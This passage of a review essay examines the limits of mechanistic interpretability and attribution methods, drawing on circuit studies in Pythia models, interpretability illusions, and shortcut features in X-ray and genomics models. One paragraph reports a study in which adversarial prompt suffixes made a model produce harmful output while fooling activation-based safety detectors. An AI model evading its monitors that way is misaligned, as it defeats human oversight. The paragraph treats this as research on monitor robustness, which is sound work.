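Adding a second criterion, that removing the circuit must cause at least one error, rejects both of the smallest circuits, because each can do the task without the other. Four circuits remain, and three of them tie for smallest: {u₁, u₂, u₄}, {u₁, u₃, u₄} and {u₂, u₃, u₄}. Unit u₄ does nothing useful in the first, but that circuit passes because removing u₄ along with u₁ and u₂ leaves only u₃, which gives the wrong answer at (1,1).

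A circuit can also be interpreted in more than one way. In the circuit {u₃, u₄}, u₃ takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 across the four input pairs. It could count how many inputs are 1, or it could represent OR, with any positive value meaning "yes". Under the first interpretation, the circuit counts the inputs that are 1 and subtracts 2 if both are. Under the second, it computes "OR but not AND". The result of swapping u₃ or u₄ between any two input pairs matches both interpretations.

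These two kinds of non-uniqueness differ in seriousness. The choice between {u₁, u₂} and {u₃, u₄} arises only because the researcher asked for a small subset. The network has two routes and adds their results, so the correct description includes both. The choice between a count and OR concerns what a unit means, and more precise measurement can help resolve it. If u₃ keeps its value from (1,1) while the input is (1,0), the circuit's score is 2, as expected for a count, whereas an on-or-off signal would give 1. A researcher who records only the answer, and not the score, cannot see this difference.

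Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic that there is a right answer. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract, and that an explanation's faithfulness to a model is therefore well defined. This faithfulness can be well defined even if current tests accept too many candidate explanations. For example, the four-unit network has one exact set of equations, and two readings of it can both pass a weak test even if one is better.

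### Different circuits, similar behaviour

Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five real language models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a random sequence of words. For example, after "A B C D", some other words, and then "A B C" again, the model should continue with "D".

The researchers sorted words by how often they occur in the models' training text and drew prompts from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control. They then used an automatic method called ACDC to extract a circuit for each condition. ACDC replaces the signal on each connection between components with one from an altered prompt, and discards the connection if the output hardly changes. The researchers used three fresh sets of prompts for each of the five conditions in each of five models, which produced 75 circuits.

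In the table, overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number found in either. To measure transfer, the researchers added the connections that appeared in only one condition to those common to all five, then compared the average accuracy gain on the other conditions with the gain on the condition the added connections came from.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer |
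|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97.0% |

Two circuits for words in the same frequency band differ almost as much as a circuit for rare words differs from one for common words, so the large difference between rare-word and common-word circuits is weak evidence of two mechanisms. The connections classed as "specific" to a band also help the other bands nearly as much as their own. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three extractions for a band. Yet across the five models, circuits were on average 99.0% to 101.7% as accurate on another extraction's prompts as on their own.

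Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many workable sets of connections, and that small differences between prompts affect which set it picks. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation in six of these models that the rules used different components, and found that the circuits in these models differed in function as well as structure.

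The largest model's circuits were not quite interchangeable. Its circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but those for more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the other circuits' connections. That is plausible, but some of the smaller circuits still leave out connections that certain inputs need. The study also does not test for differences between word positions or between internal features within a component.

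A looser test of circuits would have hidden much of this. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including those the search discarded. Applying this looser test to the connections common to all five conditions raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.

The circuits agree much better when they are described in less detail. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to reach nearly the full circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. The heads common to all conditions include most of those known to be involved in copying. Some of these attend to the previous word, and others use that information to find the earlier sequence and copy what followed. This general description stays the same when the circuit is extracted again, although the exact connections change.

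### When later components compensate

An intervention can also change how the rest of the network behaves. If later components compensate for one that was removed, which researchers call *self-repair*, the damage is smaller than the removed component's usual contribution.

*The Hydra Effect* measured how later layers compensate for a removed layer in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, on a test of factual recall. The researchers compared each layer's direct contribution to the output with how far the output fell when they removed that layer. The two often differed, and compensation typically restored about 70% of the original output. For example, a layer might add 10 to the right answer's score, but removing it would lower the score by only 3 because later layers would add 7 more. Dropout, which disables units at random during training, encourages backup routes, but this model was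 trained without it, so the backup arose in some other way.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) treats this as part of a general weakness of counterfactual tests, which miss a cause when another is sufficient on its own, as with the two components feeding an OR. The paper also gives an example to show that dependence is not always transitive. Suppose component A changes B from 1 to 2, and C is on whenever B is positive. B depends on A, and C depends on B, since setting B to 0 would turn C off. But C does not depend on A, because B is positive either way. A researcher who tested each link separately and joined them into a circuit would wrongly show A affecting C.

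Both problems have partial remedies. To detect self-repair, a researcher can compare the effect of removing a component when later components are held at their original activations with the effect when they are free to respond. To check a chain from A to C, the researcher can change A and see whether C changes. Self-repair is therefore mainly a reason to distrust a single removal that has no effect. Interventions can still find the backup components, as in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues identified the backup name movers by removing the heads they replace.

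Whether a backup component belongs to the mechanism depends on the question. An explanation of a particular output can leave the backup out if it contributed nothing to that output. Someone who wants to remove an ability from the model has to include it, because it could take over when the main component is removed.

### Waking a dormant route

Self-repair can hide a component that matters. Patching a direction in activation space can instead make an unimportant direction look important. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion.

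The illusion needs two directions at right angles. One is *disconnected*: it differs between the two prompts, but nothing later in the network responds to it. The other is *dormant*: later components would respond to it, but it has the same value on both prompts. Neither carries the answer from the prompt to the output. A direction halfway between them, however, can appear to do so:

v = (v(disconnected) + v(dormant)) / √2.

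Suppose a component holds two numbers, (d, m), and later layers use only m. The component holds (2,0) on the source prompt and (0,0) on the base prompt, and the model computes its answer through other components. Patching the whole component replaces (0,0) with (2,0), which doesn't change the output because m is still 0. Patching along v, the direction of (1,1), copies only the part of the difference in that direction and gives (1,1). Now m is 1, and the output changes as if the researcher had found where the model stores the relevant fact.

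The patch turned a difference in d, which the model ignores, into a difference in m that would normally never arise. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the general point that interventions such as patching support claims about what an edit does. Here the edit changes the output, but that doesn't show that the model uses v without the edit.

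This can easily happen in transformers. GPT-2 small's MLP blocks each have 3,072 hidden neurons but write only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden layer have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They found a direction in an MLP that seemed to encode the names' positions, but Wang and colleagues had concluded that this MLP plays a negligible part in the circuit.

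The same effect may explain why other researchers found that a small change to a layer's weights can alter a fact even when the fact does not appear to be stored there. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

They don't reject the method. They also found a direction in the residual stream that encodes the names' positions, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the components that write and read it. They recommend looking for that kind of additional evidence.

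In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that everyone would want to keep. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The two-neuron adder from the discussion of alignment search illustrates the first objection. Its neurons hold n₁ = 2S − c and n₂ = S + 2c, where S = a + b, and its output is (n₁ + 3n₂)/5. The direction (2,1)/√5 tracks S. Take a base with S = 3 and c = 3, and a source with S = 5 and c = 1:

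| | n₁ | n₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Source | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Base with both neurons patched | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Base patched along the S direction | 7 | 11 | 8 |

The last output matches the hypothesis, since 5 + 3 = 8. Yet the case has all the features of an illusion, because the two inputs differ only along (3,−1), which does not affect the output, and the S direction lies exactly halfway between (3,−1) and the dormant direction (1,3).

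The two cases can be told apart by their behavior on other inputs. In the adder, most pairs of inputs have different totals, and patching both neurons then changes the output. In the illusory example, m is always 0, so patching the whole component never changes the output. If patching part of a component has an effect but patching the whole has none, that is a good warning sign of an illusion, provided the pattern holds over many pairs of inputs rather than just one.

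### Alignment maps that can fit anything

Alignment search usually allows only rotations of activation space, so it can find only variables that lie along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the map between activations and the algorithm's variables can be any reversible function.

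They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- Every layer has a different activation for each input, so no information about the input is lost.
- Every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

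A lookup table illustrates the proof. Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, a, b and c, by an unknown method. Because each input has its own activation, a table can list S = a + b and c beside every activation. When the researcher changes S to 9, the table supplies an activation that makes the later layers output 9 + c. The intervention succeeds every time, even if the network never adds a and b first, because the table already contains their sum.

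The experiments suggest that this is a practical problem too. One task was to decide whether (x₁ = x₂) has the same truth value as (x₃ = x₄). In a small trained network, interchange accuracy with a linear map fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the separate comparisons were harder to find there. With a flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Even an untrained network reached more than 80%, though chance was about 50%.

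For language models, the proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names ("A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to") and then picks the right name. A flexible map aligned this algorithm with untrained Pythia models at 100% interchange accuracy, and also with small trained models that cannot do the task. An untrained network has not learned to follow the names, so a score of 100% is no evidence that a trained one has.

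The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that one can be found. An algorithm that stores the first input stayed near 50% in the equality task even with the flexible map, probably because the map was still too small. More importantly, the map for the language models failed, as a lookup table would, when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in its training.

The simplest reply is to restrict the map. In the largest Pythia model tested, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, accuracy with a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's own performance, while an eight-layer flexible map was near-perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this contrast suggestive but can't justify the restriction in general, because some networks may store variables in curved shapes that a linear map would miss. A map flexible enough to capture those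 shapes can also find a mechanism that the network doesn't have.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the theorem to an old dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between physical and computational states will do, almost any object implements almost any computation. The usual reply was that the mapping must preserve causal relations. The theorem shows that this requirement is too weak by itself.

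They accept the result. If a map lets a researcher control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts, they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm. This is a minimal sense of "implements", and they add that many true claims of this kind explain very little. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases.

They illustrate the difference with two ways of solving the equality task. The first compares x₁ with x₂, compares x₃ with x₄, and then compares the two results. The second compares x₁ with x₂ but computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, so it never stores the comparison of x₃ with x₄ as a separate value. A flexible map can recover that value from the first comparison and the final answer, and the second system then counts as implementing the first algorithm. But to change only the comparison of x₁ with x₂, a researcher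 would also have to rewrite the rule for the final answer.

Suppose a child solves the task with pictures of faces and shapes. If she compares each pair separately, she should be able to solve it with arrows once she learns to tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she uses the other method, we have no such reason to expect her to succeed. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as one with prices in an unfamiliar currency.

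Prediction is a sensible test, and it rules out the map that failed on new names. It can't show that only one algorithm fits, though, because two algorithms may predict the same new cases. It also supports only the claim that a description predicts the model well, which is weaker than the claim that the model works that way. The weaker claim is enough for many purposes. For the stronger one, it helps to combine tests that fail for different reasons: requiring a simple map, trying new inputs, and checking that an untrained network fails.

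### Inputs that always agree

Even a simple map can mislead if the test inputs are too alike. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model with two inputs, X₁ and X₂. An intermediate variable X₃ copies X₁, and the output X₅ copies X₃, so X₂ does not affect the output. The inputs are always equal, so only (0,0) and (1,1) occur.

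The proposed explanation is a chain in which Y₁ sets Y₂ and Y₂ sets Y₃. Y₁ is paired with X₂, the irrelevant input; Y₂ with X₃; and Y₃ with X₅. The chain passes every test. At (0,0), for example, forcing X₃ to 1 in the model and forcing Y₂ to 1 in the chain both give an output of 1. Yet the chain is wrong about which input is the cause. If (1,0) occurred, the chain would predict 0 and the model would output 1.

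One commenter replied that explanations of typical behaviour are still useful, and that this one should simply state the condition "x₁ = x₂". The post's author answered that the condition makes the predictions correct but doesn't make the explanation a good account of the mechanism. That seems right, because "the output copies X₂" is false of this model even when the two inputs are equal.

Running the model on (1,0), an input nobody would otherwise have tried, solves the puzzle in this example, although the author doubts that it has an easy fix. The test intervened on the intermediate variable but never gave the two inputs different values. Correlated features caused the same problem for Shapley values, and the remedy has the same drawback, since some combinations may be unlike anything the model normally receives. Nobody can try every combination on a language model. Another comment showed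 that, for any finite set of inputs, one can construct a model that matches a given explanation on all of them but not on the next input. Researchers therefore need to specify which inputs and interventions an explanation covers.

### If a behaviour has many possible mechanisms

Some AI safety researchers are more pessimistic. They borrow the idea of *multiple realisability* from the philosophy of mind, where it means that different physical states can produce the same mental state. They argue that if a network can produce a behaviour through many different activations and routes, breaking the network down into causal parts will be of limited use for predicting or controlling it.

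Their other evidence, besides self-repair, is a 2024 study in which Bailey and colleagues tested detectors that check a language model's activations for signs of harmful output. Attackers searched for additions to a prompt that would make the model produce such output while its activations looked harmless. The attacks still produced harmful output more than 90% of the time, and the detectors caught almost none of it. When the defenders retrained their detector after each attack, the attackers got past it more than 70 times.

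This is strong evidence against relying on a detector that learned what harmful activations usually look like, but weaker evidence against mechanistic explanation. A detector can fail because it tracks something that usually accompanies harmful output but doesn't help produce it. Bailey and colleagues' attackers also searched specifically for inputs that would defeat the detectors, whereas the claims in most circuit studies cover only ordinary inputs. And researchers discovered self-repair by intervening on components, so its existence is weak evidence that causal analysis cannot handle it.

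The argument also confuses the claim that many networks could produce a behaviour with a claim about how a particular network produces it. A network with fixed weights processes a particular input in one way. Its mechanism may include several routes, and a different input may use different ones, but this makes an account of the mechanism longer, not impossible. The pessimists' case is stronger on control, because a safety measure that blocks one route gives little assurance if training could produce another or an attacker could find one.

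Multiple realisability is common in engineering. Jonas and Kording point out that many electrical engineering students know several ways to build the same part of a chip. Nobody thinks these students understand adders any less as a result, because "adder" describes what the different designs have in common. The debate over the Clock and Pizza algorithms reached a similar conclusion, that the two are alike at one level and differ at another.

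A higher-level description leaves out details, however. An engineer who knows only that a circuit is an adder can't tell which transistor to replace. Sager and colleagues' two networks for modular addition both computed with waves on circles, but one kept more of its accuracy when they deleted neurons at random. A researcher who wants to predict the effect of a deletion needs the more detailed description, and that is the level at which current tests most often leave several candidates.

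## Does a feature the model relies on cause the outcome in the world?

A feature can affect a model's prediction without affecting the outcome, as with the film reviewer's star rating. Even complete knowledge of the network doesn't rule this out.

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a tube to drain the trapped air, and the tube shows up on later chest X-rays. A model can therefore diagnose many cases by detecting the tube, which is a result of the disease rather than its cause. Erasing the tube from the image would lower the predicted probability of a collapsed lung, but pulling the tube out of the patient could make the lung worse.

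*Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* notes that chest tubes appeared in about half of the pneumothorax images in an earlier study, whose algorithm may have detected the tube rather than the disease. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* found that the classifier CheXNet performed poorly on pneumothorax cases without tubes, whatever the size of the pneumothorax, and notably better as the share of cases with tubes rose. This suggests that CheXNet relies on the tubes, though only editing them out of the same images would establish it. A model that relies on tubes works worst for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

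### Markers on COVID-19 X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) ran the editing test in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained networks to detect COVID-19, using the same approach as several published systems. The positive images came from scientific publications and other online sources, and the negative ones from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis.

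Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted laterality markers, the labels that distinguish left from right on an X-ray. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the one typical of negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the odds. The heat maps had correctly identified what the networks relied on, but laterality markers don't cause COVID-19.

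The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Testing on new data therefore exposed much of the problem, but not all of it, because patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. A network could rely on positioning and still do well on the Spanish images. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

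### What reliability and faithfulness leave out

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, use the COVID-19 case in a general argument. Scientists often train a model, explain it, and read the explanation as a finding about the phenomenon. That finding can be false even when the two checks that seem to justify it give perfect results. *Reliability* compares the model's predictions with real outcomes, and *faithfulness* compares the explanation with the model, but neither compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works.

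More data may not help if, for example, every sick patient lies down for an X-ray and every healthy one stands. In this example, one model relies on the lungs and another only on the patient's posture.

| Patient | Lung model | Posture model |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, lying | sick | sick |
| Healthy, standing | healthy | healthy |
| Sick, standing | sick | healthy |
| Healthy, lying | healthy | sick |

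If every sick patient is X-rayed lying down and every healthy patient standing up, a model that detects the disease and a model that detects posture will have identical records, however many hospitals take part. A single sick patient X-rayed standing up would distinguish them. Without such a patient, researchers have to edit signs of disease into an image without changing the posture, or find a hospital that X-rays everyone in the same position. To do either, they need knowledge of the disease or the hospitals that the models' predictions don't provide.

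A faithful explanation would help here, because it would highlight the lungs for one model and the posture for the other. A radiologist would then know at once which model to reject. But Oh and Jin argue that the radiologist's knowledge comes from outside the model and its explanation. In research on a poorly understood disease, perhaps nobody has that knowledge, and this is where people most want to get it from the explanation.

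### Perfect prediction with different parts

Even when a model relies on no misleading feature and never makes a mistake, a faithful explanation of the model may not show what causes the outcome in the world. Oh and Jin imagine two such models, only one of which is organised like the phenomenon it predicts. Both are perfectly reliable and have perfectly faithful explanations, so reliability and faithfulness give no reason to believe one explanation's account of the phenomenon over the other's.

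Suppose Network B, which computes |x₁ − x₂|, predicts the reading of a balance that shows the difference between the weights in its two pans. For weights of 3 and 1, its first unit contributes 4 and the other two together contribute −2, which gives the right answer, 2. This account of the network is complete, but the balance doesn't produce a 4 and then subtract 2. Its reading comes from the weights pulling on opposite ends of a beam. A circuit describes the network in more detail than attribution scores do, but it still describes only the network.

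If an experimenter sets the weights in this example and the network predicts every reading correctly, then the first weight does affect the reading, by as much as the network's outputs indicate. Only the steps between the weight and the reading remain unknown. Oh and Jin's case of the perfect model therefore weakens claims about mechanism more than claims about which inputs matter, provided that the model's predictions were tested in experiments and not just against observed cases.

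Most scientific models learn from observed cases, and their circuits can fail even on the simpler question of what affects what. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) traced circuits in models trained on gene activity in individual cells, then compared the links between genes in these circuits with the results of experiments that suppressed one gene at a time. Across 282,250 pairs of genes, the circuits predicted the right direction of change 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between the predicted and measured sizes of the changes was only 0.038.

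This is probably because the models had learned which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes regulate which. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. It compared effects inside one model, scGPT, with four sets of gene-editing experiments, and only one positive correlation remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The circuits may still describe the models accurately.

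### Possible and actual explanations

Philosophers distinguish *how-possibly* explanations, which describe causes that could produce a phenomenon, from *how-actually* explanations, which identify the causes that do. Network B's arithmetic is one way a device could produce the balance's readings, but the balance actually produces them with its beam.

Oh and Jin take the distinction from the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who thinks neural networks can offer how-possibly explanations. According to them, Sullivan sees a network as similar to a highly idealised scientific model, which can be useful despite being false in many respects. The network need not resemble what it models, as long as something else, such as a well-confirmed theory, connects what it has learned to the world.

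Another philosopher, Juan Durán, defends *reliabilism*, the view that a good enough track record can justify believing a model's output without an explanation of why it is right. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions. For example, a doctor can reasonably trust a well-tested model's diagnosis without knowing how the model reached it. They object only when someone uses the same track record to support a claim about mechanism.

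These positions are closer than they may seem, because Sullivan's view already requires outside evidence and Durán's concerns a different kind of claim. Oh and Jin add that even a how-possibly explanation needs some outside support, because otherwise nothing separates a serious hypothesis from a quirk of the training data. They require only that the hypothesis can be tested.

Some researchers already caution against reading perturbation results as proof of cause. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis*, a study of an inflammatory disease of the spine, deleted seven genes one at a time from the input to a model of cell activity. It ranked the genes for further study by the size of the resulting change and described this measure as "not direct causal proof".

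### Features that only cancel noise

A model may also rely on a feature that has no connection with the outcome at all. Suppose a clinic weighs people with their backpacks on and records the weight of each backpack separately. A model can then predict body weight exactly:

body weight = scale reading − backpack weight.

If light and heavy people carry similar backpacks, the backpack's weight alone doesn't help predict the person's weight. It helps only when subtracted from the scale reading, which includes both. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*.

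Suppose a model predicts a person's weight by subtracting the weight of their backpack from the scale reading, and that the average person weighs 65 kg and carries a 4 kg backpack. For someone who weighs 70 kg and carries 5 kg, the interventional Shapley values are +6 for the scale reading and −1 for the backpack. Both are correct, and they add up to the 5 kg by which this person exceeds the average weight. But a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that people with heavy backpacks tend to be lighter.

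One way to detect a suppressor is to test whether each feature the model uses predicts the outcome on its own. A feature that fails this test may be a suppressor, or it may be a cause that works only in combination with another feature. For example, if the two inputs to XOR are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, neither input alone predicts the output, but together they determine it.

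In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) investigated whether attribution methods can tell informative features from uninformative ones. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on 9,600 photographs, some with a translucent watermark. The table gives the percent chance that a network ranks a random dog picture and a random cat picture in the right order.

| Watermark in the training images | Test images like the training images | Test images with the watermark on half of each class |
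|---|---|---|
| On 80% of dogs and 20% of cats | 92.3 | 79.0 |
| On half of each class | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| On no images | 89.8 | 87.1 |

Only the first kind of network had learned to use the watermark as a clue, and its performance fell sharply when the clue stopped working. The attribution maps hardly reflected this difference. In all three kinds of network, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when a watermark was visible and about the average when it was not. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, depending on the method, while whether the training watermarks were informative explained only 2% to 3%.

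The researchers then reversed the colour code, so that dark pixels, rather than bright ones, had high values. The pictures looked the same and the networks learned equally well, but three of the five methods now mostly gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area received without a watermark. Those methods apparently respond strongly to the size of the pixel values.

The study tested one type of network and five methods based on gradients or on passing scores back through the layers. It did not test occlusion or LIME, so its figures don't apply to them. A map that highlights the watermark can also be right about the model. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when watermarks appeared, so they evidently responded to them. But a highlighted watermark could not show whether the network had learned a shortcut. A more direct test would be to add and remove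 the watermark and check whether predictions shift towards "dog".

### Inputs that depend on one another

Explanations can also mislead by changing inputs in ways that the world does not allow, a problem already familiar from Shapley values with correlated features. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, address it with a definition of an *actual cause* by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. For a prediction, a set of feature values is an actual cause if it meets three conditions:

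1. The features have those values, and the model makes that prediction.
2. Changing the features would change the prediction, possibly while certain other features stay at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The analyst also supplies a structural causal model of the inputs, so that changing one feature updates the features that depend on it.

The case study concerns SNAP, the main food-assistance programme in the United States. A network predicts which households' benefit decisions contain an error, so that officials can decide which to review. It has 20 yes-or-no inputs, and the programme's rules determine ten of them from the other ten. For example, "has an elderly or disabled member" is "yes" if either "has an elderly member" or "has a disabled member" is "yes". If a household has an elderly member but no disabled member, a method that ignores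 the rules can change "has an elderly member" to "no" and leave the combined input at "yes", which describes a household that cannot exist.

Strobel and colleagues looked for every cause of the network's decision to flag each of 11 household profiles. When they ignored the rules, they found 1,118 causes. Of these, 167 (14.9%) were spurious, because the prediction no longer changed once they updated the dependent inputs. Only 166 exactly matched a cause found with the rules. The remaining 785 still changed the prediction but included more features than necessary. Applying the rules reduced the median number of causes per profile from 50 to 23.

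The researchers note that the 14.9% applies to one network and a simplified version of the rules. More importantly, even the correct causes cause the network's flag, not the error in the benefit decision. The network classified 62.8% of test households correctly, while always answering "no error" would have been correct for 60.3%, so what makes it flag a household may have little to do with why a caseworker made a mistake.

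### Perturbing the phenomenon as well

To learn what causes the outcome, researchers need evidence from outside the model, such as new data, independent theory, or experiments on the phenomenon. In the neuroscience paper *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (2026), Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues show how an experiment can overturn a ranking of models based on fit. They simulated two brain circuits, each with areas A and B. Signals travel only from A to B in one circuit and in both directions in the other. The two circuits behave almost identically when undisturbed.

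The researchers fitted two kinds of network to recordings from each circuit. The generic kind could form any connections, while the constrained kind followed some known facts about the brain, such as that inhibitory neurons rarely reach other areas. The researchers then simulated optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons on or off, by perturbing area B in the circuits and the networks. The table gives the distance between each network's activity and the circuit's, so lower is better.

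| Circuit | Trials | Generic network | Constrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | undisturbed | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| | B perturbed | 1.15 | 0.25 |
| Two-way | undisturbed | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| | B perturbed | 1.22 | 0.28 |

The generic networks fitted the undisturbed recordings slightly better but failed badly when area B was perturbed, although their errors varied a lot. Sourmpis and colleagues report the same reversal with recordings from mice. Choosing networks by their fit to undisturbed recordings would therefore have favored the ones that did worse under perturbation.

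Theory also contributed, because the constraints came from earlier neuroscience and not from the recordings. The two most important constraints were that inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area and that each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. Some other realistic details did not clearly help. Oh and Jin caution that developers who build known structure into a model can't then claim to have discovered that structure by explaining the model. The model may also work differently from the brain at a finer level than the constraints specify.

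### From a perturbed model to an edited genome

Genomics is well suited to such tests, because researchers can make the same change in a model's input and in a cell's DNA. An *enhancer* is a stretch of DNA that increases a gene's activity when certain proteins bind to it. Each protein recognises a short pattern of DNA letters, called a motif. Dalal, McAnany and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model*, trained a network called BPNet to predict from the DNA sequence where five proteins bind in mouse trophoblast stem cells, which can develop into part of the placenta. They then tested one of the patterns it had learned:

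1. **Perturb the input.** They inserted motifs into random sequences. A motif for the protein TFAP2C raised the predicted binding of another protein, TEAD4, more than 2.5-fold when the two proteins' motifs were close together, and less when they were further apart.
2. **Predict a specific change.** In an enhancer near the gene *Rin3*, the two motifs are 20 letters apart. Moving them 60 letters apart lowered the predicted binding of TEAD4.
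3. **Test the DNA in a reporter.** They attached the original and altered enhancers to a gene for a light-producing enzyme and put both into cells. The altered version produced less light.
4. **Edit the genome.** They used CRISPR to make the change in the cells' own DNA. TEAD4 binding fell there, as did two markers of enhancer activity, while other enhancers stayed the same.

The first two steps are ordinary perturbation experiments and show only what BPNet relies on. The last two change the DNA itself, so their results are evidence about the cell. Moving a motif also alters letters at its old and new positions, and those edits might have effects of their own. But the researchers also moved the motifs closer together in two other enhancers, and the light increased in both. Side effects of the edits would be unlikely to match the prediction all three times.

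These experiments support the claim that the distance between the motifs affects the enhancers' activity, but they do not show how TFAP2C helps TEAD4 bind. In a related finding, two TEAD4 proteins bind cooperatively to a pair of motifs with a fixed spacing. Dalal and colleagues simulated these molecules and saw weak, short-lived contacts between the proteins. Until someone observes those contacts in a cell, they are a how-possibly explanation of the cooperative binding.

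In *Retracing and rewriting the evolutionary trajectories of mammalian developmental enhancers*, Li, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) made many more changes and found where a similar model's predictions fail. The model, ChromBPNet, predicts how accessible a stretch of DNA is to proteins. For five mouse enhancers, they repeatedly chose single-letter changes that the model predicted would raise or lower accessibility. They then made the altered DNA and measured its activity in mouse cells.

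Making between one and seven changes was enough to reduce activity to background levels in all five enhancers. Increasing their activity was less predictable.

| Enhancer | Initial activity | Changes at peak activity | Increase at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparc* | low | 36 | 9.3-fold |
| *Bend5* | low | 27 | 4.7-fold |
| *Gata4* | high | 4 | 1.8-fold |
| *Epas1* | high | 2 | 3.2-fold |
| *Lama1* | high | 7 | 4.4-fold |

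In the three enhancers that were already highly active, measured activity soon peaked and then tended to fall, while predicted accessibility kept rising. Li and colleagues suspect that the altered sequences had become too unlike the natural DNA in the training data. Accessibility is also only a rough guide to activity, so the model could predict accessibility correctly and still mislead researchers about activity.

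In a separate experiment, they rebuilt three of the enhancers from inactive ancestral versions by adding the same mutations in different orders. A mutation's effect varied two to three times as much across orders as across repeated measurements. A single score for each DNA letter cannot represent this dependence on order, however accurate the model is.

The measurements also come from one type of cell. The *Gata4* enhancer's sequence has changed little across mammals, but the enhancer is inactive in these cells in mammals other than rodents. The researchers infer that it has another function elsewhere in the body, so a DNA letter that makes no difference in this experiment could still matter there.

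## What sequence of evidence leads from reliance to mechanism?

No test described so far rules out every rival explanation, so combining tests helps most when each new test targets a rival that the earlier ones could not exclude. A perturbation experiment is a sensible first test because it takes little compute, specifies the behaviour to be explained, and provides the pair of inputs needed for activation patching.

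Hu and colleagues set out five principles for the next steps, including the distinction between relevance, role and organisation. They draw the principles from neuroscience, where researchers faced most of these problems first.

| Principle | Tempting shortcut | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis | A search over neurons found a neuron, so the neuron is the right unit | Does the computation survive without it, or need a larger group? |
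| Separate information that is present from information that is used | A classifier can read the information from the activations | Does changing the information change later steps? |
| Separate relevance from role | Removing the component changes the answer | Does the effect match one proposed operation and not its rivals? |
| Separate roles from organisation | Every component has a label | Which roles depend on which? |
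| Look for what stays the same | The account fits one network | Does it hold under other conditions and after retraining? |

For all five, the result depends on how the researcher measures it. Patching results, for example, vary with the corrupted input and the output measure.

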